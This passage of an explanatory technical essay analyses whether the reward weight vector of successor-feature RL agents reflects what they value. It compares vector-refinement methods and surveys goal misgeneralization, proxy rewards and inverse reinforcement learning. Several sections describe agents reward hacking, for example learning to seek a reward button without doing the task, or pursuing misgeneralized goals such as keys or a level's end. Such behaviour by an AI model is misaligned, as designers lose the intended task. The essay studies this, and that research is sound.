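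Least squares reduces only the reward errors. Reducing the difference in visits directly would require already knowing the best policy, so Tu and colleagues use a substitute. They conjecture that the visits will be about right if the vector reproduces the high rewards and keeps them above the low ones. This substitute often helps but isn't guaranteed to work. Suppose a coin is worth 1 and a berry 0.9, and the agent should take a berry now over a coin on the third step. A vector that values the berry at 0.5 keeps the order but makes the agent choose the coin.

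Their method, BLS, refines a vector as follows:

1. Fit a vector z by least squares.
2. Split the sampled states into a high-reward set G and a low-reward set N.
3. Change z to reduce the sum of a margin loss and λ times a trust-region loss.
4. Rescale z to length 1, and repeat steps 3 and 4 for 500 rounds.

The margin loss is

log Σ_G exp(−φ·z) + log Σ_N exp(φ·z)

The first term of the loss raises the reproduced rewards in G, and the second lowers those in N. The states with the lowest reproduced rewards in G and the highest in N have the most influence. For example, if the loss uses values of 0.2 and 0.9 for two high-reward states, the state with 0.2 affects z about twice as strongly as the state with 0.9. The trust-region loss is the average squared difference between the rewards that z reproduces and those that the least-squares vector reproduces. A large λ keeps these two sets of rewards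 close.

The researchers tested this on OGBench, a set of simulated navigation and object-handling tasks with sparse rewards. They used five methods of learning features. In one of them, HILP, the distance between two states' features represents how hard it is to get from one state to the other. The table gives average success over nine environments, with three random seeds each.

| Features | Least squares | Refined vector |
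|---|---|---|
| Laplacian | 13.0% | 18.0% |
| ICVF | 25.8% | 28.3% |
| HILP | 31.1% | 39.1% |
| Forward-backward | 40.8% | 44.8% |
| TD-JEPA | 32.6% | 45.3% |

With HILP features, the refined vector did about as well as an agent trained specifically to reach goals and given each goal directly, which succeeded 37.7% of the time. Success at handling two cubes rose from 2.8% to 25.6%, which accounts for almost a third of the average gain, but success with one cube fell slightly. When the agents saw images instead of exact positions, average success also rose for all five kinds of features, though for ICVF only from 23.2% to 23.3%.

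The refined vector and least squares differed most in the HILP maze experiment that varied the number of features. The refined vector stayed between about 80% and 88% at every feature count, while least squares fell to 9.2% with 500 features. With 1,000 features, least squares rose to 22.0%, and the refined vector averaged 82.7% but varied a lot between seeds.

These gains aren't evidence that the refined vector describes the reward better. By definition, the least-squares vector has the smallest squared reward error on the data used to fit it, so no other vector can beat it there, even after rescaling. On other data, either vector could have the lower error.

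The method also improved performance on tasks with dense rewards, including 18 of 20 control tasks and 42 of 45 humanoid tasks. For these tasks, the researchers kept the cosine similarity between the refined and original vectors at 0.95, an angle of about 18 degrees. The average humanoid score still rose from 0.496 to 0.648, where 1 is expert performance. Vectors that look almost the same can therefore produce noticeably different behaviour.

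Tu and colleagues acknowledge that the margin loss is only an empirical stand-in for the difference in visits and that the best λ depends on how sparse the rewards are.

### Adjusting the vector for return

Other methods adjust the vector by estimating the return directly. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Sikchi, Tirinzoni and colleagues, 2025) proposes two such methods. Both start from the least-squares vector and let the agent practise the new task.

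The first, ReLA, keeps this vector as the reward weights w and trains a small extra network to predict the return from the reward residual. It then adjusts only z to increase the total predicted return. Although w and z start out equal, anyone interpreting this agent has to distinguish between them.

The second, LoLA, draws several vectors from a normal distribution, runs each vector's policy from the same state for 100 or 250 steps, and moves the centre of the distribution towards the vectors with higher returns. This requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state.

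Across four pre-trained models and 64 tasks, the two methods improved returns by 10% to 40% within a few tens of episodes. LoLA improved steadily, while ReLA often got worse before it got better. ReLA also moved z much further from its starting point, yet on the standard control tasks the two ended with similar returns. Very different vectors can therefore perform equally well, and similar vectors can perform differently, so cosine similarity is a poor guide to behaviour.

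To find the cause of the original shortfall, Sikchi and colleagues also searched for a better z using the reproduced reward φ·w instead of the true one. If pre-training had worked perfectly, the policy for w would already have been the best one for that reward. The search still found better policies, so part of the shortfall came from errors in training the policies. Searching with the true reward gave even better results, which suggests that errors in reproducing the reward also contributed.

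Adjusting the vector can compensate for such errors, but it makes the vector harder to interpret. Suppose the penalty for a scratch is only 0.5, so the true weights are (1, 1, −0.5), and the agent predicts 0.4 for the coin instead of the correct 0.81. It values left at 0.5 and right at 0.4, so it goes left, although right is better. Raising the coin weight to 1.5 increases the value of right to 0.6. The agent then goes right and collects more reward, but its coin weight no longer matches the coin's true reward of 1.

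*Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (Asadulaev, Bobrin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the return without any practice. Its method, ZOL, uses a forward-backward model to estimate how much more often the policy for each candidate z would visit each recorded state than that state appears in the recordings. ZOL weights the recorded rewards by these estimates and changes z to increase the weighted average, with penalties for straying too far from the data or the starting vector.

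A simple ring-shaped world shows why the weighting is useful. Most of the recorded states were near the inner edge, and the standard method fitted the rewards there but blurred the pattern elsewhere. The adjusted vector recovered the pattern much more clearly. An adjusted vector can therefore fit the recorded data worse on average and still describe the reward better where it matters for the task. A reader should calculate the residual on states the agent visits, as well as on the data used for the fit.

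Comparisons of these methods don't all agree. Asadulaev and colleagues report that ZOL raised the average return on 16 control tasks from 592.5 to 627.2, and average success on OGBench from 0.45 to 0.47. In tests by Tu and colleagues, success on OGBench was 40.2% with ZOL and 40.8% with least squares. Refining the ZOL vector with BLS raised success to 44.3%.

Averaged over all five kinds of features, BLS reached 35.1% in those tests, least squares 28.7%, LoLA 27.7% and ReLA 20.8%. LoLA and ReLA had 20 practice episodes per task, while Sikchi and colleagues allowed up to 300 on different tasks. Rewards in OGBench are sparse, so 20 episodes may contain few to learn from.

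### How failures show

When a test fails, the pattern of results usually points to the cause. In many behaviour foundation models, for example, a separate policy network receives z and chooses the action, so changing the weights that multiply ψ changes the calculated values but not the behaviour. The behaviour changes only if the tester changes the policy network's input.

If the agent is still using an outdated w, its behaviour matches the vector the reader has but no longer suits the task. If only the reader's copy is outdated, the agent's behaviour stops matching that copy.

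A vector adjusted for return can look like an outdated one, because in both cases the agent's behaviour matches the vector but the rewards don't. Replacing the vector with a new least-squares fit helps to tell them apart, because the agent's return should rise if the old vector was outdated and will probably fall if it was adjusted for return.

| Failure | After changing one weight | Predictions of new choices | Further check |
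|---|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate ψ | The action switches, but not at the weight that real feature counts imply | Correct with the agent's own ψ, often wrong with real feature counts | Run the policy and compare the counts with ψ |
| Separate policy network | ψ·w changes but the action doesn't | Often correct on familiar tasks, less reliable on new ones | Change the policy network's input |
| Agent uses a stale w | The action changes as predicted | Correct | The residual is large on recent rewards, and refitting w raises the return |
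| Reader has a stale copy of w | Nothing changes | Wrong where the old and new tasks favour different actions | Log w where it multiplies ψ |
| Vector adjusted for return | The action changes as predicted | Correct | The residual is larger than for least squares, and refitting probably lowers the return |

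## Does the vector state what the agent values?

Even an accurate readout of the reward weight vector w doesn't settle whether the agent values what the weights describe. The answer depends on whether the reader wants to know the reward the designer meant, the agent's estimate of the reward it received, or what the agent pursues in its behaviour.

### Three questions about the same berries

For the agent that has seen ten thorny bushes and ten coins, these questions have different answers. The designer meant (1, 1, −1), and ridge regression gave the agent (0, 0.91, 0). The table shows what each vector predicts at the fork with the clean berry.

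| Question | Vector | Predicted choice |
|---|---|---|
| What reward did the designer mean? | (1, 1, −1) | Berry |
| What reward does the agent estimate? | (0, 0.91, 0) | Coin |
| What does the agent's behaviour pursue? | (0, 0.91, 0), or any other vector that fits its choices | Coin |

The agent takes the coin. Someone who reads (0, 0.91, 0) from its memory can predict its choices correctly and still be wrong about the designer's reward. This happens even though every reward the agent received was the intended one, because the agent never found a berry without a scratch.

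The estimate can also be correct and still differ from what the designer intended. If the designer forgets to penalize scratches, the program computes reward with the weights (1, 1, 0), and the agent estimates those weights correctly and walks into the thorns. If a separate policy network chooses the actions, the agent's behaviour may not follow the estimate at all.

### The case for calling it a preference

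Much of the literature calls w a preference. Abdulhai and colleagues, for example, use "task", "goal" and "preferences" interchangeably for it.

The best argument for calling w the agent's values is that w plays the role of a preference. On a common view of action, people choose by combining what they think will happen with how much they want it. A successor-feature agent chooses by combining the features it expects to encounter, given by ψ, with how much each one counts, given by w. If a preference is whatever weights expected outcomes in a decision, then w is a preference, however simple the agent.

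This view makes preferences too easy to acquire. The program in the robot-arm experiment gives the agent a weight of 1 for target 7 and later a weight of 1 for target 8, so the agent would prefer first one target and then the other. But a shop assistant who charges the listed prices doesn't come to like the expensive goods better. A defender of the view can reply that hunger also comes and goes, and a hungry animal really does want food. That seems right, but "preference" then means little more than the current setting of the rule that picks actions.

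### The case for calling it a regression coefficient

Barreto and colleagues compared w to taste, but they also described fitting it as a supervised learning problem, like predicting house prices from past sales. On this view w is a prediction, and unlike a taste, it can be wrong. The zero for berries in (0, 0.91, 0) is a mistake about the reward, and a clean berry starts to correct it. Someone with a copy of the agent's log could also fit the same three numbers in a spreadsheet, so fitting them doesn't require wanting coins.

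*Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) gives a more general reason to distinguish reward from goals. Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that these usually concern the task rather than the reward. For example, if a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can, the presses strengthen the computations for recognizing trash and picking it up. If the robot later works out what the button does, it has no particular reason to press it, because no past reward has strengthened plans to do so.

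In response to the objection that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with the reward. If the goal is the only red object, for instance, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects.

A successor-feature agent chooses actions by ψ·w, so its prediction of the reward determines what it pursues. Turner's essay implies that an accurate prediction of the reward may reveal little about an agent's goal, but a note added in 2023 limits the argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and have no w.

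Part of the argument still holds, because the agent maximizes predicted φ·w and not the reward signal. Suppose a button at the fork gives a reward of 5 and no feature records pressing it. The feature vector for a press is (0, 0, 0), so the step-by-step update changes nothing, and the agent won't learn to seek the button however often it presses it by accident.

If we add a feature for pressing the button, with a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.1, two presses raise its weight to 0.95, which is more than the coin on the right is worth (0.81). The agent then prefers the button to the coin, so it takes reward without doing the task. Whether a successor-feature agent can pursue the source of its reward in this way depends on its features.

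The strongest reply to Turner concerns agents that learn to track the reward. In the online discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), the writer Gwern describes a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A simple network that receives no input learns to pull the left lever. If the reward then moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one until further training changes it. A recurrent network that sees its past rewards switches levers after perhaps five failures, even though its trained parameters are frozen. The same policy-gradient training can therefore produce an agent that repeats a previously rewarded action or one that changes its action when the reward moves.

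A weight in w can be a revisable estimate or something close to a final goal, depending on whether the agent is still learning w. When the berries went bad, the agent with 5% forgetting stopped taking them after five. Its berry weight is an estimate it can revise, so berries matter to it only while they bring reward. With learning off, the agent would take bad berries forever. No future reward can change the weight, so "berries are worth 1" is as close to a final goal as this agent gets.

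*Two notions of a goal* (2025) makes a similar distinction between the success metric that shapes an agent and the target states it acts to reach. After training ends, the agent only chooses actions, while an agent that keeps learning is also still being shaped by the metric. A readout should therefore state whether the agent was still learning w.

### The case for judging by control

A third position is that a weight states a value to the extent that changing the weight changes what the agent pursues. This separates cases that the other two positions treat alike. Editing the spreadsheet doesn't affect the agent, and neither does editing w in the trained agent of Ma and colleagues, although that w may predict rewards well. But editing the scratch weight at the fork makes the agent go through the thorns.

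A thermostat also passes this test, since turning its dial changes the temperature it maintains. Anyone who thinks that valuing something requires endorsing it, or minding its loss, will object that the definition is too weak. It is weak, but it covers what a reader of w usually wants to know, which is what the agent will try to bring about, and nobody could tell from w alone whether the agent endorses anything.

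A better objection is that the control test doesn't distinguish indifference from ignorance. The zero weight for berries passes the test, because raising it to 1 makes the agent take the clean berry. The agent acts as if it were indifferent to berries, but we wouldn't call a person indifferent to a fruit they had never tasted on its own. Bayesian regression records this difference as uncertainty about the weight, so the third position works better if a reader reports that uncertainty along with the weight.

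### A key with a weight of zero

Suppose a locked door stands between the agent and a coin. The agent can pick up a key on the first step, open the door on the second and take the coin on the third. A fourth feature records picking up a key, and w = (1, 1, −1, 0). Fetching the key has successor features of (0, 0.81, 0, 1), so it is worth 0.81. The agent goes straight for the key because it leads to the coin, which provides all of that value, even though the key itself has a weight of zero.

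The agent fetches the key even though the key's weight is 0, because w holds what the task rewards in itself and ψ holds what leads to it. Setting the coin weight to 0 makes fetching the key worthless. Another test is to open the door in advance, so that the agent can reach the coin on the second step. Going directly is then worth 0.9 and the detour for the key is worth 0.81, so the agent leaves the key. If the key had a weight of 0.2, the detour would be worth 1.01 and the agent would still make it.

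*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) describes a maze game built on this distinction. The task rewards opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. In levels with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that wants only chests behaves almost the same as one that also wants keys for their own sake, because both collect keys and open chests. In levels with 10 keys and 3 chests, the two usually behave differently, because the second agent makes long detours for keys it can't use.

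In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on a version of this game with twice as many chests as keys, then tested them with twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although they could use only half of the keys. Sometimes they spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the inventory display. This is goal misgeneralization, in which an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its training rewarded.

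These agents had no w, but a successor-feature agent could behave in much the same way with a key weight of exactly 0, so the behavior doesn't show that the weight is positive. In the training levels, nearly every key leads to an opened chest. If ψ still predicts this when chests are scarce, the agent will collect useless keys because ψ overestimates how many chests they will open.

### Values outside the vector

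An agent's choices also depend on which features it has, and w has no entry for a missing feature. If no feature records trampled flowers, the agent tramples them whenever that is quicker. It would do the same if the feature existed with a weight of 0, but then someone could find the entry in w and change it.

The discount factor is less obvious. Suppose a clean berry is on the first step to the left and two coins are on the third step to the right. With γ = 0.9 the coins are worth 1.62, so the agent goes right. With γ = 0.5 they are worth 0.5, so the agent takes the berry. The two agents have the same w, but most people would call the first more patient, and patience sounds like something an agent values. The discount factor affects choices through ψ, so a reader who looks only at w will miss it.

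Availability causes a different problem. If half the bushes are bare and the feature records reaching a bush, the fitted weight is 0.5. As a regression coefficient, this correctly gives the average reward for reaching a bush. Calling it a preference suggests that the agent likes berries half as much as coins. The test of control supports the narrower claim that the agent pursues bushes at half the rate of coins. An agent that liked berries would prefer a bush with visible berries to a bare one, but this agent has no feature that distinguishes them.

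### A feature that tracked the reward only in training

A weight can also be right throughout training and wrong afterwards. Langosco and colleagues showed the equivalent behaviour in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end, still avoiding enemies and obstacles. It still reached the coin somewhat more often than an agent that couldn't see it, so it hadn't ignored the coin completely.

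Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which varying the coin's position within the last 20% of the level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

None of these agents had an explicit w. Langosco and colleagues used PPO, a policy-gradient method in which one part of the network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates future reward during training. The critic is the closest thing these agents had to a readable value, and it was misleading too. Its estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. In levels where the agent could pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor took the agent through it in all 114 cases. Someone reading the critic would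 have concluded that the agent's goal was to be at the wall, but the agent just kept moving right.

With a successor-feature agent, a reader might find the problem earlier. Suppose the agent has one feature for the coin and one for the end of the level. In training the two always occur together with a reward of 10, so ridge regression gives each a weight of about 5. A reader can see from the data that the two features never occurred separately, and can set the end-of-level weight to 0 before anyone moves the coin.

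This requires separate features for the coin and the wall. Training on these levels would do little to make a network learn them separately. It might learn one feature for both, with a weight of 10 and no residual. If a reader named this feature "coin", the weight would be accurate, and overwriting it would change the agent's behaviour as predicted in every training level, but the name would be wrong. The reader would have to move the coin and check whether the feature moves with it to discover the error.

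It is hard to predict which feature an agent will follow. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, also used PPO agents in mazes, but found that shape usually mattered more than colour.

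### Goals left over from earlier training

Brown and Young trained 298 agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained many of them on a second object. They tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects and recorded which object it reached first. For the agents trained without distracting objects, a model that gave each object a single score predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the pairs not used to fit the scores. These agents' choices were fairly consistent, although the training did not require this.

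These agents had no w either, only networks with 4.8 million parameters. Brown and Young nevertheless predicted the agents' choices from a vector of ten numbers, one per colour or shape. They simulated how the vector would change during training, using 57 settings shared by all the agents, rather than fitting a separate vector to each one.

In the simplest version, where all features are equally easy to learn, each stage of training raises the weights of the goal's features by equal amounts until the goal reaches a fixed value. This is the same arithmetic as the step-by-step update, with the fixed value in place of the reward. If that value is 4 and the weights start at zero, training gives these results:

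| Training | Red | Cross | Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red plus only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red plus | 3 | 2 | 1 |

After the first stage of the second row, red and cross each have a weight of 2. A red plus is then already worth 2, so the second stage adds only 1 to red and 1 to plus. The agent still favours crosses, and its weight on plus is half of what it would have been without the first stage. If black has a weight of 0, the agent prefers a black cross to a black plus, although its latest training rewarded a plus.

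Brown and Young observed these effects in the real agents: old values persisted, and repeated features became stronger and held back new ones. Their model, fitted only to agents with one stage of training, also predicted the choices of agents with two stages. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so the model may not capture the effects of order very precisely. Brown and Young also trained each agent with only one random seed.

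This is good evidence that a short weight vector can describe what an agent pursues even when the agent doesn't store one. But such a vector only summarizes the behaviour, so editing it wouldn't redirect the agent. It also differs from the vector that best fits the latest rewards, which needs no weight on crosses. A successor-feature agent that refits w for every task wouldn't keep the old goal in w, though traces of it could remain in learned features or in ψ.

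### Correlated proxy rewards

In CoinRun the reward was correct, but the agent learned the wrong goal from it. Designers can also reward a proxy, which only correlates with what they want. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) studies proxies that correlate positively with the true reward in the situations some reference policy visits. In other situations, the two rewards can differ by any amount. Reward hacking occurs when an agent trained on the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

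An agent's reproduced reward can correlate perfectly with the true reward and still lead it to the worse choice. For the agent with weights (0, 0.91, 0), the correlation is exactly 1 on its bushes and coins. Suppose one coin is immediately to the left, behind two thorny branches, and another is on the third step to the right. The agent values left at 0.91 and right at 0.74, so it goes left and gets two scratches. The true values are −1 for left and 0.81 for right, so a reference policy that always took the later coin would do better.

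Liu and colleagues try to prevent such failures by training the agent against the worst reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. In one version, this worst reward is a weighted sum of known features. In a traffic simulation, the proxy rewarded vehicle speed, while the true reward used commuting time. In a pandemic simulation, the proxy left out a political feature whose weight in the true reward was 10, as large as the weight on infections.

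Both versions had better worst-case results than an earlier method that keeps the agent close to the reference policy. When the worst-case calculation included features of the true reward that were missing from training, the general version lost little, but the version based on weighted features got worse because reweighting the known features can't protect against a missing one.

The weight vector in this work describes the reward under which a given policy would do worst, so a large weight marks a weakness of the policy. It isn't part of the agents, which are ordinary policy networks trained with PPO. Someone who mistook it for w, the reward weight vector of a successor-feature agent, might report that the agent strongly values what it handles badly.

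### What behaviour cannot settle

Stored vectors can mislead, but watching an agent, even for a long time, generally can't settle what it values either. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) characterized all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal and found that there are typically many.

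*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how much ambiguity about the reward remains with unlimited data. One source is potential shaping, which can move the reward from picking up the coin to arriving beside it. Another is moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. For example, if half the bushes are bare, a reward of 1 for each berry found leads to the same behaviour as a reward of 0.5 for each bush reached.

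More analysis of the same behaviour can't remove the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from ambiguous data is at least as ambiguous as the data. A stored w can distinguish rewards that behaviour can't, but the extra detail describes the agent's estimate. If two vectors lead to the same choices in every possible situation, the test of control gives no reason to say that one describes what the agent values better than the other.

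The ambiguity is often harmless. According to Skalse and colleagues, it matters only if the candidate rewards lead to different results in the intended use. For example, the choice between (1, 1, −1) and (0, 0.91, 0) makes no difference at the original fork, but it does among clean berries.

Langosco and colleagues connect this ambiguity to goal misgeneralization by distinguishing two causes. Some changes to the rewards, such as doubling all of them, never affect which policy is best. Other rewards, such as one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the end of the level, agree in the situations the agent has met but can differ in new ones.

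Cao, Cohen and Szpruch proved in 2021 that an observer can identify an agent's reward from its behaviour under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments. Their proof applies to problems with entropy regularization, where the agent deliberately keeps some randomness in its choices.

The coin at the original fork shows why this helps. With γ = 0.9, going right is worth 0.81 whether the agent gets 1 for taking the coin on the third step or 0.9 for arriving beside it on the second. If γ drops to 0.5 and the rewards stay the same, going right is worth 0.25 in the first case and 0.45 in the second. If going left then gave an immediate reward of 0.3, the agent would go left in the first case and right in the second, so we could tell which reward it is pursuing.
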